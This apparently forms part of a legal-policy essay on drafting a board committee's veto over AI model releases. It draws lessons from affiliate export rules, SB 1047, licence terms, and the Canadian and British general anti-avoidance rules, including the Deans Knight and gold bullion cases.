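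The rule was in force for only six weeks before the department suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The bureau, which runs export controls for the department, said it had not considered the public comments for this decision and would consider them in later rulemaking. The suspension therefore doesn't show that the department has accepted industry's objections. There is also little evidence about the rule's long-term costs, since most of what is public comes from companies that wanted to change it.

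A developer would find most of this tracing easier, because it knows which companies it has invested in and what its contracts let it do. Its investors' other holdings and its licensees' owners are harder to trace. For those, a drafter could adapt the business council's proposal for a safe harbour, under which an exporter could rely for 365 days on official company records, a report from a reputable data provider and a signed statement from the customer. A licensee could sign a similar statement every year and report any change of control at once.

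### SB 1047's clause on corporate structure

SB 1047 contained a different remedy for corporate groups, one that courts would have applied after something had gone wrong. The bill would have required them to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, so that the state could collect the whole amount from any one of them. A court would first have had to find that the companies, in developing their structure, took steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and that as a result the structure stood in the way of recovering penalties or damages or obtaining an injunction.

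"Purposely" would have excluded a structure that shielded the group by accident. "Unreasonably" was needed because limiting liability is an ordinary reason to form a subsidiary, and a test of purpose alone would have covered a large share of corporate groups. The bill did not define "unreasonably". Putting a dangerous model in a company with no assets a week before launch would be a strong case of unreasonableness. A developer that had set up a poorly funded subsidiary two years earlier to satisfy a lender would have had a credible defense, even if it also welcomed the protection from liability.

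The second condition would have excluded some deliberate schemes, because the parent's motives would not have mattered if the subsidiary could afford the penalty and obey an injunction. The phrase about developing the corporate structure may also have left a gap. A developer that assigned its model by contract to a subsidiary it had owned for years could have argued that it had not changed the structure.

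Even at its widest, the clause extended liability but not the duty to seek review. The bill's duties fell on the "developer", the person that performed the initial training. A sister company that launched the model might have had to help pay after a breach, but the clause would not have required it to do anything beforehand. A review committee needs that company to seek its review before the launch.

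The bill's definition of "person" may have been the better way to reach affiliates. It included any "group of persons acting in concert", so if two affiliates had trained a model together, the state could have argued that they were a single developer and that both owed all the duties. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court will test either provision. But a drafter could define "the developer" in a deployment veto to include anyone acting in concert with it to train or launch a model, and the parent could agree to that definition on behalf of the group.

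### Carrying a veto into a licence

None of these definitions applies to an independent licensee. Under SB 53, for example, handing a model to a partner counts as deployment by the developer. But the partner is not itself a frontier developer unless it has trained a frontier model, so if it later offers the model to millions of people, that launch does not trigger the developer's duties a second time.

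The developer therefore has to write the committee's powers into the licence. A short version might read:

> The developer need not deliver any model that the committee has not approved. The licensee must obtain the committee's written consent before putting a model to a new use, and must impose the same duty on anyone it allows to offer the model to others. The committee may inspect records of use and may suspend any use by notice. The developer may end the licence if the licensee does not comply.

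Approval before delivery is the strongest of these terms because it depends on the developer rather than on the licensee's good behaviour. If a licence entitles a partner to every new model as soon as it is ready, a refusal by the committee puts the developer in breach of contract, and the prospect of damages gives management a reason to press for approval. The words "need not deliver" prevent that breach and so remove the pressure on management.

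A licence can require a partner that receives a model for one purpose to get consent before using it for another. Microsoft would then have had to ask before moving a model from internal trials into the India test. The licence has to define a new use, though, or the parties will argue about it as they argue about "release". It could list the approved products, countries and permissions and treat anything else as new. A bank that licenses a model to summarise documents would then need consent before letting it make payments, but not before using it in a second office.

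The licensee must also pass the duty on, or it could sublicense the model to a company that has not accepted it. Sublicensees should bind their own sublicensees too. The clause above limits this requirement to people who can offer the model to others, since it would be unreasonable to make every customer of a partner's app promise to consult the committee. Anyone who receives a copy of the weights should probably sign as well, even for private use.

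The committee can use inspections to check whether the licensee has kept its promises. Usage logs would normally be enough, and the licensee can remove its customers' private information from the logs before handing them over. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it already has many of the records, and the committee can ask the developer for them without troubling the licensee.

A committee can suspend one product for a fortnight much more readily than it can terminate a major licence. Termination could cost both companies billions of dollars and would probably lead to a lawsuit, so a committee would hesitate to do it over a doubtful safety report. The licence should say that the licensee cannot claim damages for a suspension made in good faith, because otherwise every suspension would carry some of the cost of a termination.

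A committee of the board usually can't sue in its own name. The developer is the party to the licence, and the managers who run the developer may not want to enforce a term against their largest customer. The sample clause therefore lets the committee's notice take effect without any action by management. The drafter should also require the committee's consent to any amendment or waiver of these terms, because CIBC was able to waive part of Benchmark's veto.

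A licence can give the partner duties without relieving the developer of its own. SB 1047 would have enforced this by voiding any contract term that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to someone else in return for access to its products. Without such a law, a developer could be tempted to accept a weak promise and an indemnity from its partner, which would protect the developer's finances but give the committee no more control than before.

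### What is public about Microsoft's licence

Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is the obvious agreement to test against these terms, although the companies have published only summaries of it. In October 2025 they announced that Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the reorganised company and had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. These rights included any models developed after OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, subject to appropriate safety guardrails. In April 2026 the companies announced an amendment that kept the 2032 date, made the licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

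Microsoft's 27 per cent stake does not make it an affiliate on the ownership test, and it does not control OpenAI, so any restriction on Microsoft has to come from the licence. The reference to guardrails is the closest thing to a safety condition in the summaries, but which models it covers may be disputed, and the summaries do not explain what the guardrails are or who decides whether they are adequate. The licence runs until 2032, so a committee that wants stricter conditions before then will need Microsoft to agree to them.

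The October announcement also gave Microsoft rights, until 2030 at the latest, to OpenAI's research, including models intended only for internal use or research. Microsoft might therefore have had a claim to a model that OpenAI never meant to launch. It is not clear whether these rights survived the April amendment. A drafter can cover unlaunched models by making approval depend on delivery to the licensee rather than on a public launch.

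The summaries leave most of the other questions open, including whether OpenAI must deliver each new model, whether a refusal by its Safety and Security Committee would excuse it from doing so, and whether anyone at OpenAI can inspect or suspend Microsoft's use. They do not mention the joint Deployment Safety Board. The contract may contain good terms on all these points, but outsiders can't tell. The committee's power under the memorandum to halt a release is less useful if the licence obliges OpenAI to give Microsoft the model anyway.

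The April amendment also makes consistency harder. When a developer sells through several cloud companies, each contract needs the same terms, since a partner with a weaker contract can keep offering a model that the others have suspended. The committee could approve one standard schedule of safety terms and require the developer to attach it to every licence.

### Once the weights have left

How much a suspension achieves depends on where the weights are. If the developer runs the model and the licensee only sends requests to it, the developer can cut off access in minutes. If the licensee has its own copy, the committee can send a notice, but it works only if the licensee obeys, voluntarily or under a court order. The developer can ask the licensee to certify that it has deleted every copy, but has no reliable way to check.

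SB 1047 had this limit. The bill would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" only of models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it would not have had to switch off a copy on someone else's machines. The duty to report safety incidents involving derivatives was qualified in the same way.

The bill would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A licence can borrow this idea by letting the licensee run the weights only in named data centres, whose operators have agreed to suspend the model when the committee tells them to. The committee can then go to an operator that does not profit directly from the model. This works only while the licensee keeps the weights in those data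 centres.

When a developer publishes a model, it often doesn't know who downloads it. Those people may accept a licence, but someone who gets a copy from a friend may never see the terms. A court order that stops one company from using the model would not affect any other copy. The committee should therefore vote separately on each form of access, so that approval for customers to send requests to the developer's servers does not also allow management to give a partner the weights, and approval to give a partner the weights does not also permit publication.

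## A general anti-avoidance rule applied: Deans Knight in Canada

A licence or a definition of "affiliate" covers only the avoidance methods its drafter thought of. Tax legislators address the same problem with a general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR. Canada's is a useful example because in 2023 its Supreme Court applied the rule to a contract that gave an investor almost all the benefits of controlling a company without the votes that legally define control.

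### Why Parliament added a general rule

American judges developed a similar idea without a statute. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor. If United Mortgage had sold the shares and passed her the money, she would have owed tax on a dividend. According to Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering, 55 S. Ct. 266*, United Mortgage instead formed a new company, Averill, on 18 September and transferred the Monitor shares to it three days later. Averill issued all its shares to Gregory, dissolved within days and gave her the Monitor shares, which she sold at once.

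In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Gregory's steps matched the tax code's description of a corporate reorganisation, which would have reduced her tax. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her anyway. Justice Sutherland saw no real reorganisation because the company Averill had done no business beyond those steps and nobody had intended it to. Lawyers cite the case as an early statement of substance over form, the idea that a court should look at what a transaction does and not only at its legal form.

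Canada's judges were more cautious. In *Stubart* (1984), they rejected a purely literal reading of tax law but also refused to require every tax-saving transaction to have a business purpose. Parliament thought this inadequate and enacted a GAAR in 1988, as the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005) recounts.

By then Parliament had spent years closing loopholes one at a time, and each longer rule had created new loopholes. Corporate tax revenue in 1985–86 was 1.2 billion Canadian dollars below the first forecasts, and officials blamed the shortfall mainly on the unexpected use of past losses. A 1987 government paper added that a specific amendment does not affect transactions that taxpayers have already completed.

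### The three questions

The rule is in section 245 of the *Income Tax Act* (Government of Canada, 1985). In Canada Trustco, the court reduced it to three questions:

- **Benefit:** did the taxpayer reduce, avoid or defer tax?
- **Avoidance:** did the taxpayer arrange the transaction primarily to get that benefit? (Parliament loosened this test in 2024.)
- **Abuse:** did the transaction defeat the object, spirit or purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on?

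The taxpayer has to disprove the tax benefit and the avoidance transaction, while the tax minister has to prove abuse. If abuse is unclear, the taxpayer wins. The court admitted that the line between legitimate and abusive planning is "far from bright".

The taxpayer in that case was a mortgage company that bought trailers for 120 million dollars and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary. It borrowed about 100 million dollars of the price, but the seller paid its rent in advance, so the company took little financial risk. It claimed 31.2 million dollars of depreciation for 1997 against its other leasing income. The government argued that Parliament had meant the deduction for people who put money at risk. The court held that the provisions referred only to "cost", which meant the price paid, and that Parliament had mentioned risk expressly where it wanted risk to matter.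 The company kept its deduction, which shows that asking about a provision's purpose does not always favour the authority. On the same day, in Mathew v. Canada, the court asked the same questions about losses transferred between taxpayers, and the government won.

### Control without the votes

A Canadian company can deduct past losses from later profits. It loses this right if a person or group acquires control of the company, unless it carries on the same or a similar business. Courts had long read "control" as owning enough votes to elect most of the directors.

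Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug research company, had nearly 90 million dollars of unused losses, research expenses and tax credits at the end of 2007. It had no profits to set them against, and that November it had only six months' cash left. Its finance chief told the board that the deductions might fetch 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar. But if an investor bought the company and gave it a new business, the deductions would be worthless.

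The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) describes how Forbes and Matco Capital, a venture capital firm, got around this in 2008. Forbes became a subsidiary of a new company, Newco, which took over its assets and debts, leaving Forbes a shell with little but its deductions. Matco paid about 3 million dollars for a debenture, a kind of loan, that it could convert into 35 per cent of the shell's voting shares and all of its non-voting shares, together 79 per cent of the equity. Newco kept the other 65 per cent of the voting shares, and Matco guaranteed Newco at least 800,000 dollars for them, whether or not Newco sold them.

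Under the contract, Newco could do little with those votes. Without Matco's consent, the shell could not issue shares, pay dividends, change its by-laws or do anything except consider a business opportunity that Matco found. Newco could refuse the opportunity but would lose the guarantee. Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through a company that did not sign the contract. If every shareholder had signed, the contract could have counted as a unanimous shareholder agreement, which can confer control in law.

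Matco found its opportunity that December. Deans Knight Capital Management, a fund manager, wanted to buy corporate debt that had become cheap in the financial crisis. Instead of forming a new company, it used the shell, which took the name Deans Knight Income Corporation and raised just over 100 million dollars from the public in March 2009. Over the next four tax years, the shell deducted nearly 65 million dollars of Forbes's old losses and expenses. The tax at stake was about 21.6 million dollars. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) said it had prepaid this amount in 2014 and would now forfeit it.

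### Four accounts of one rule's purpose

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sides accepted that Matco had never acquired control in the legal sense, that there was a tax benefit and that the transactions were avoidance. They disputed only whether the transactions were abusive. That depended on the purpose of the loss rule, which the judges described in four ways.

The Tax Court held in 2019 that the rule was meant to stop newcomers from manipulating a company's losses through "effective control". It found that Matco had no such control, so there was no abuse. In 2021 the Federal Court of Appeal changed the phrase to "actual control", found that Matco had it and reversed the decision. Seven of the eight Supreme Court judges agreed with that result but not with the reasoning. Justice Rowe, writing for them, said that both courts had invented a new test for control when they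 should have explained why Parliament cared about control.

He looked for the reason first in the text. The rule cancels losses only when a company's control and its business both change, which suggested that Parliament was concerned with whether the company was still effectively the same taxpayer. He then looked at neighbouring provisions. One treats an option to buy shares as control if the holder acquired it to avoid the loss rule, and another ignores certain transfers between related parties. Both suggest that Parliament cared about more than who held the votes.

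The rule's history supported the same conclusion. The original 1958 rule applied when more than half the shares passed to people who had owned none at the end of the year of the loss. A commentator soon noticed that a buyer could escape it by acquiring a single share before that date. In 1963 Parliament switched to a test of control, but its purpose stayed the same. The finance minister said he wanted to stop people "trafficking" in defunct companies for their losses.

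Rowe concluded that the rule exists to stop unrelated people from taking over a company to use its losses against the income of a different business, for the benefit of new shareholders. He found that by 2009 the company had new assets, shareholders and business, and only the deductions connected it with Forbes. Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control by contracting for a say over the directors and a veto over most of what the company could do.

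Justice Côté, dissenting, thought that the rule's purpose was only to deny losses after an acquisition of voting control. In 1988 Parliament had defined a looser test, control by influence, for other parts of the Act but had left the loss rule unchanged. She argued that if a gap is that easy to foresee, Parliament probably meant to leave it, and using it is not abuse. A fixed test also lets investors know in advance whether a failing company's losses will survive, which makes them more willing to rescue it, whereas functional equivalence "has no known boundaries". She added that the trial judge had believed testimony that Newco had a genuine choice about selling its shares, and that the majority had no good reason to discount it.

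Rowe replied that a test of influence would have caught too much. It would have covered, for example, a lender whose harsh loan gave it power over a struggling company, even if the lender never used that power. Parliament could sensibly prefer a test based on votes for ordinary cases without wanting to protect schemes designed to get around it. On these facts Rowe has the better argument, because the price Matco paid varied with the value of the deductions and the contract would have penalised Newco if anyone had acquired control. Côté's worry about later cases is harder to answer. Rowe accepted that an arrangement short of voting control is not always abusive, but he did not say how many of Matco's rights would have been too many. *Blurred Lines* (Ding 2023), a note on the case, describes the decision as paving the way to a "results-driven" regime.

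The judges also disagreed about how much harm this uncertainty does. Rowe observed that GAAR cases mostly involve well-advised parties, and that the 2009 prospectus had warned investors of a possible challenge to the deductions. Côté thought such warnings were too routine to prove anything.

### The 2024 amendments and later judgments

The government was already planning a stronger rule and had published a consultation paper, *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Government of Canada), in 2022. In *Deans Knight Income Corp*, Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts (2023) saw the court's decision as a reason to rethink the amendments, but Parliament enacted them in 2024. Vern Krishna's *GAAR and The Westminster Principle* attributes the amendments to frustration with the tax agency's mixed record under the old wording.

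The government can now establish avoidance more easily. The earlier text of the *Income Tax Act* exempted a transaction arranged "primarily for bona fide purposes" other than the tax benefit. Under the new text, a transaction is avoidance if obtaining the tax benefit was "one of the main purposes". A deal with a strong commercial reason can therefore be avoidance if saving tax was another main reason, although the government must still prove abuse.

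A significant lack of economic substance now tends to show abuse. The Act's examples include a transaction that hardly changes the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss, and one whose expected tax saving exceeds its other expected returns. The mortgage company in Canada Trustco might find its case harder to win today, because the prepaid rent had removed most of its risk.

Parliament also added a penalty of 25 per cent of the extra tax. If all of the 21.6 million dollars in Deans Knight had been tax, the penalty would have been 5.4 million. A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by disclosing the transaction under the Act's reporting rules, or by showing that it reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about a nearly identical transaction. If the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction, the amendments give the tax agency three years beyond the usual time limit to reopen the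 return and apply the GAAR.

Two recent appeals, both about transactions that predate the amendments, show that results remain hard to predict. Rotfleisch & Samulovitch's *Case Comment* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal refused to apply the GAAR to Quebecor, a media group that had used losses through a series of internal transactions. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the decision means that judges cannot use the GAAR to infer limits that Parliament never enacted.

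Three months later the same court ruled for the government against DAC Investment Holdings. DAC, an Ontario company, had moved its legal home to the British Virgin Islands before making a gain on shares, so that it would stop being a Canadian-controlled private corporation and owe less tax on the gain. *Federal Court of Appeal Reverses Tax Court and Applies GAAR to Non-CCPC* (Karlin and Brar, 2026) explains that the court found the move abusive. The Tax Court had reached the opposite conclusion after 57 pages of analysis, which *The First Five FCA Tax Decisions of 2026* (Blakes, 2026) cites as a sign of the "inherent uncertainty" in such cases. The dispute may continue, since the Supreme Court of Canada has opened a file on it. The GAAR let the Canadian judges consider the purpose of DAC's move, whereas the Delaware judge who let The Trade Desk move to Nevada considered only whether the charter's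 words covered a conversion.

### The same questions in a deployment veto

To find a benefit under a veto, the committee would ask whether the developer had avoided or postponed a review that it would otherwise have needed. Canadian courts may compare a transaction with what the taxpayer might reasonably have done if no tax had been at stake. For a private preview, the natural comparison is an open launch, which would have gone to the committee even under the weak clause invented earlier.

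The avoidance question, which concerns purpose, transfers less well to deployment vetoes. It protects ordinary business from large tax bills, whereas reviewing an innocent preview only delays the developer, and honest motives do not make a dangerous model safer. Purpose could decide whether a manager faces discipline, but the committee should not have to prove it before reviewing a model. The idea of economic substance is more useful. A preview looks like a launch if customers pay the full price, nobody studies the results and access has no end date.

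For the abuse question, the committee needs to know what the veto is for. Rowe could draw on decades of amendments and parliamentary speeches, and the judges still described the loss rule's purpose in four ways. A company clause may have nothing behind it except board minutes, which are often brief and confidential. The board should therefore write the purpose into the clause:

> The committee reviews a model before outsiders can use it because a dangerous model can do irreversible harm, and because managers who want to launch it are poorly placed to judge its dangers.

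This wording gives the reasons for the veto instead of repeating its trigger. If the stated purpose were "to ensure that the committee approves public releases", a private preview would not defeat it. "To keep AI safe" would be too broad, because the committee could invoke it against almost any decision. Under the wording above, correcting a spelling mistake in the interface does not defeat the purpose, but a preview for ten thousand customers does, because outsiders can use the model and only managers have judged it.

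An arrangement like Matco's would also fail. Suppose a veto applies when the developer "transfers" a model to a partner. The developer keeps the model on its own servers but signs a contract that lets the partner choose the products, set the model's permissions and block changes. The developer has not transferred the model, but the partner's customers are using a model that the committee never saw.

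Côté's objection would matter most where a veto depends on a numerical threshold. If review is compulsory above 100,000 users and a developer stops its preview at 95,000, management can say that the board chose the figure and the committee must respect it. The committee can answer that the figure was only a rough sign of wide use. Both readings are reasonable, so the drafter should state which thresholds are safe harbours, below which no review is needed, and which are proxies, below which the committee can still require review.

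### A remedy that works before release

Matco signed its contract in 2008 and the Supreme Court gave judgment in 2023. The delay did limited damage because the dispute was about money. Section 245 lets the government recalculate the tax as if the benefit had never arisen, and Deans Knight had already paid a deposit. Nobody can reverse the release of a model once the public has downloaded its weights. A GAAR in a veto therefore has to work before release. Management has to tell the committee about a doubtful arrangement, and the release has to wait until the committee has decided whether the arrangement defeats the veto's purpose. If outsiders already have access through the developer's servers, the committee should be able to suspend that access while it decides.

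An AI deployment veto should also differ from Canada's rule, which gives the taxpayer the benefit of the doubt. When a developer is about to publish weights, doubtful cases should go to review, because a needless review does far less harm than a mistaken release. For a small trial that the developer can switch off in minutes, giving the developer the benefit of the doubt may be better.

Canada's minister has to persuade an independent court that a transaction is abusive, and Britain also consults an outside panel. But a committee would both make the accusation and decide it, and management could fairly object to that. The objection is weaker if a finding leads only to a review in which the committee may still approve the release. As the Delaware cases suggest, the clause should expressly give the committee this power.

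Product managers rarely have the advisers a tax planner has, so uncertainty will bother them more than it bothered Matco. The committee can help by circulating short reasons for each finding within the company. It can also excuse anyone who reasonably relied on an earlier finding, as the Canadian penalty rule does, and copy the Canadian incentive to disclose by not disciplining a manager who reports a doubtful arrangement in advance, even if the committee rejects it.

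## How Britain limits its general anti-avoidance rule

Britain had no general anti-avoidance rule until 2013, when Parliament enacted one under the name "general anti-*abuse* rule" and placed several limits on the tax authority's use of it. A committee with a deployment veto needs similar limits, because a rule broad enough to cover any workaround managers might devise can also cover ordinary product work.

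The general anti-avoidance rule is in sections 206 to 215 of the *Finance Act 2013*. It lets HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, cancel a tax advantage if it comes from "tax arrangements" that are "abusive".

### A wide test of purpose and a narrow test of abuse

An arrangement is a tax arrangement if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of its main purposes, so HMRC does not have to prove what anyone was thinking. Canada also adopted this wording in 2024. Under the British rule, "arrangements" include an informal understanding, "whether or not legally enforceable". A deployment veto could borrow that phrase, since a developer and its partner can plan a launch without signing anything.

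The purpose test covers much ordinary behaviour, such as saving through a pension for the tax relief, but the abuse test excludes most of it. Arrangements are abusive only if, given the tax provisions involved, entering into them or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test.

Suppose the owner of a small company pays herself mostly in dividends because they are taxed less than a salary. One tax specialist thinks this is reasonable, since the law lets her choose either. Another thinks pay for work should be taxed as pay. If the test were whether her choice was reasonable, a judge who agreed with the second specialist could rule against her. Under the British test, she wins even before that judge, because a reasonable person could hold the first specialist's view. The test does not depend on how many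 experts defend a scheme, so an absurd scheme would still fail even if ten paid advisers called it reasonable.

Under the Act, a court must consider whether the results fit the principles and policy of the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangements are meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The Act also lists signs of abuse, such as a loss for tax purposes that is much greater than the economic loss. Following established practice can count in a taxpayer's favour, but only if HMRC had indicated that it accepted the practice. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer could not defend calling a launch a preview merely by showing that its competitors do the same.

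### The burden of proof, the guidance and the panel

In court, HMRC must show both that the arrangements are abusive and that its adjustments to the tax bill are "just and reasonable". The court must take into account HMRC's guidance on the rule as it stood when the taxpayer entered into the arrangements, so HMRC cannot strengthen its case by rewriting the guidance afterwards.

An advisory panel has to approve that guidance. It also gives opinions on the cases that HMRC refers to it, and HMRC must complete this procedure before an adjustment under the GAAR can take effect. *Dirty dozen*, Drysdale's review of the first twelve opinions, explains that three members consider each case and normally report within 60 days of receiving all the material. They can find the arrangements reasonable or unreasonable, or say that they lack the information to decide. HMRC must consider the opinion but does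 not have to follow it, and a court must take it into account. Since 2016 HMRC has been able to apply one opinion to equivalent arrangements, so the panel does not need to give a separate opinion on each case when hundreds of people have bought the same scheme.

The panel is not fully independent of HMRC. HMRC's commissioners appoint its chair and members, according to the panel's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*. Taxpayers can send the panel their arguments, but only HMRC can refer a case to it.

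### Gold bullion for two directors

The panel gave its first opinion in July 2017, on a scheme that Wired Orthodontics, a company owned by its two directors, had used in 2014. The directors wanted about £300,000 from the company without paying income tax on it. The First-tier Tribunal's *Wired Orthodontics Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023) sets out what they did:

1. The company set up a trust for its employees and undertook to pay it £300,000 within ten years.
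2. The company agreed to buy £300,000 of gold bullion for the directors, who in return took over its debt to the trust.
3. The directors sold the gold at once and used the proceeds to pay the company's bill for it.
4. Because they had paid its bill, the company now owed them £300,000, which they later drew in cash.

The directors argued that they had not received earnings, since they owed the trust as much as they had been given. They also had to deal with Part 7A, a set of rules Parliament introduced in 2011 to tax pay disguised as loans or other benefits from trusts. Part 7A reduces the taxable amount when an employee gives something in return for an asset. The directors had promised to pay the trust in return for the gold, so on their reading the taxable amount was zero. The company also claimed an immediate deduction for the cost.

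In *Redacted and sub-panel approved version of Opinion Notice* (2017), the GAAR Advisory Panel first considered the steps taken. It saw no reason except tax for using gold, which the directors sold immediately. Using cash would have left everyone in much the same position and saved the dealing fees. It was normal for a company to set up an employee trust, but abnormal for the employees to take on the company's obligation to fund it.

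The panel then concluded that, without the contrived steps, the company would most likely have paid the trust, which would have lent the money to the directors. Part 7A would have taxed that loan in full, and the company would have had to wait for its deduction until the directors paid tax. The scheme's results therefore conflicted with the policy of the rules.

Finally, the panel considered why one subsection of Part 7A denied the reduction to arrangements connected with tax avoidance, while the subsection the directors relied on had no such condition. It found no obvious reason for the difference and thought it "inconceivable" that Parliament had expected the tax to fall to zero. It concluded that the omission was a shortcoming and that the scheme was designed to exploit it. In the Warner case, by contrast, a Delaware judge treated a comparable omission as deliberate.

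HMRC and the directors disagreed about whether the directors would ever pay the trust. The panel did not need to decide, because the scheme was unreasonable either way.

### Opinions, penalties and the missing court decision

*First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour* (Stein, 2022) reports that by September 2022 the panel had published twenty opinions in HMRC's favour and then one in a taxpayer's. The taxpayer's case, summarised in HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 26 April 2022* (2022), concerned a loan repaid through transactions between companies in a group. The panel found it reasonable both to enter into the arrangements and to carry them out.

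HMRC has since published opinions under at least eight more dates, which gives a rough total of 29. The total is approximate because one scheme can produce several notices, as the gold scheme did for the company and each director. There may also be unpublished opinions, since HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017) explains that HMRC publishes only those it can anonymise. The most recent published opinion, HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026), went against a scheme for disguising pay. The April 2022 opinion still seems to be the only one in a taxpayer's favour.

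Parliament added a penalty in 2016. A taxpayer who files a return that relies on an abusive tax advantage owes a penalty of 60 per cent of the tax HMRC recovers under the GAAR, on top of the tax itself, so someone who tried to avoid £100,000 could owe £160,000. Canada's penalty is 25 per cent. HMRC can also penalise advisers who enabled a scheme, but *Penalties for enablers of defeated tax avoidance* (2019) first requires a completed GAAR case or a panel opinion on the same or equivalent arrangements.

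As of early December 2026, no court or tribunal seems to have applied the British GAAR. The best opportunity to apply it was the gold scheme case. In January 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the directors had received taxable earnings under ordinary law, because the £300,000 was a reward for their work. It also refused the company's deduction. HMRC had relied on the GAAR only in case its other arguments failed, so the tribunal did not consider it. In August 2024 the Upper Tribunal found no arguable grounds for an appeal, as Taxation's *Taxpayers had no arguable grounds for appeal* (2024) reported.

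Tax Journal describes this as the first case in which HMRC relied on a panel opinion before a tribunal, and suggests that the 60 per cent penalty deters people from appealing. That is plausible for later schemes, but it does not explain why so few people appealed over schemes that, like the gold one, predate the penalty. Some taxpayers may have read the panel's opinion and settled.

The tribunal's approach is encouraging for drafters. It interpreted "earnings" according to its purpose and looked at the combined effect of the steps, so it did not need a general anti-avoidance rule. Similarly, a good functional definition of external access should settle most disputes about a deployment veto before anyone has to argue about avoidance.

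### When a vague standard costs less than a precise rule

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully, by when someone works out what the law requires. The legislator does this work before people act if the law is a rule, but a judge does most of it afterwards if the law is a standard, so people who want to comply have to predict the answer. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to follow and apply. If many people do much the same thing, it takes less work to settle the answer once in a rule. If the conduct is rare or varied, much of the effort of writing a rule would go on cases that never arise.

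Suppose a developer could spend 200 hours writing a detailed rule about model updates and then one hour applying it to each update, or spend 10 hours writing a standard and 5 hours applying it each time. After *n* updates, the rule has taken 200 + *n* hours and the standard 10 + 5*n*, so the rule takes less total time from the 48th update onward. A company that updates its models every week would reach that point within a year. If the same hours applied to a rule about an unusual kind of partnership that comes up twice a year, reaching that point would take 24 years.

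These sums assume that the number of cases does not depend on the wording, but in tax it often does. David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) argues that when a rule gives the wrong answer for a rare transaction, taxpayers look for that transaction and make it common. Legislators can respond by writing a rule for every oddity, which makes the law extremely complicated, or by keeping the rules simple and using a standard as a backstop. The gold scheme is a good example. Hardly any employer would pay its directors in bullion for ordinary reasons, so a drafter could sensibly have ignored this until someone began to sell it as a scheme.

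The British experience gives less support to the hope that a backstop keeps the other rules simple. The tribunal noted that the subsection used in the gold scheme had no anti-avoidance condition "at the time", which suggests that Parliament has since added one. If so, Parliament wrote a specific rule even though it already had a GAAR.

### Too uncertain, or too weak

A common rule-of-law objection to any GAAR is that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. A general rule lets an official declare afterwards that a transaction was unacceptable, even if it complied with every specific provision. HMRC (2021) says in its guidance that British taxpayers must also apply the rule themselves, by correcting any advantage from an abusive arrangement in their own tax returns, even if HMRC has sent no notice and the panel has given no opinion. Phillips and Stewart (2013),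 in *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance*, complained that the meaning of "abusive" was still not clear-cut for arrangements unlike the examples in the guidance.

The double reasonableness test is a fairly good answer to this objection, because a taxpayer in real doubt will often have a reasonable view to rely on. The guidance also helps. In April 2013, some eighteen months before the directors received their gold, HMRC published an example about rewarding employees with platinum sponge, a form of the metal that they could sell at once, and concluded that the steps were contrived. The directors therefore had warning. The uncertainty is more serious for a new kind of transaction that resembles none of the examples, which is also where a general rule is most useful.

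Other critics think the British rule is too weak. Richard Murphy, a tax campaigner, had drafted a much broader General Anti-Avoidance Principle, which the MP Michael Meacher put before the House of Commons in September 2012. In Tax Research UK's *The GAAR Interim Advisory Panel* (2013), Murphy said he had agreed to serve on the interim panel that reviewed the first guidance, and that he thought a limited GAAR was better than none. But he objected to the membership of the permanent panel. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) gives his complaint that all six members were tax professionals and none came from civil society. He expected HMRC to be cautious about referring cases to the panel.

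The panel's members have found against nearly all the schemes they have seen, so they have not protected their profession's schemes. This answers only part of the criticism, because HMRC chooses the cases, and the panel would have the same record if HMRC referred only schemes that almost no one would defend. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found that at least 80 per cent of the 19 opinions it examined concerned contrived employment schemes, a narrow range for a rule that applies to most of the main taxes on income, gains, property and inheritance.

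### Why the rule's effect is hard to measure

The opinions cannot show how much avoidance the GAAR has prevented. A scheme that the rule deters is never referred, and a cautious adviser who abandons an acceptable transaction leaves no record either. A low number of cases could therefore mean that the rule works well, that HMRC seldom uses it or that it deters too many acceptable transactions.

Comparing companies' tax bills before and after the GAAR took effect would not isolate its effect, because other measures changed at about the same time. Britain cut its main rate of corporation tax from 24 to 23 per cent in April 2013, just before the GAAR took effect, which reduced the reward for avoidance. The following year Parliament let HMRC demand disputed tax in advance from users of certain schemes. A better study would compare transactions that the GAAR covers with similar ones that only the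 other measures affect, but it would need confidential tax returns, and companies could still move from one kind of transaction to the other. No published study seems to have isolated the GAAR's effect. The case for its safeguards rests mainly on argument and on a few opinions about blatant schemes.

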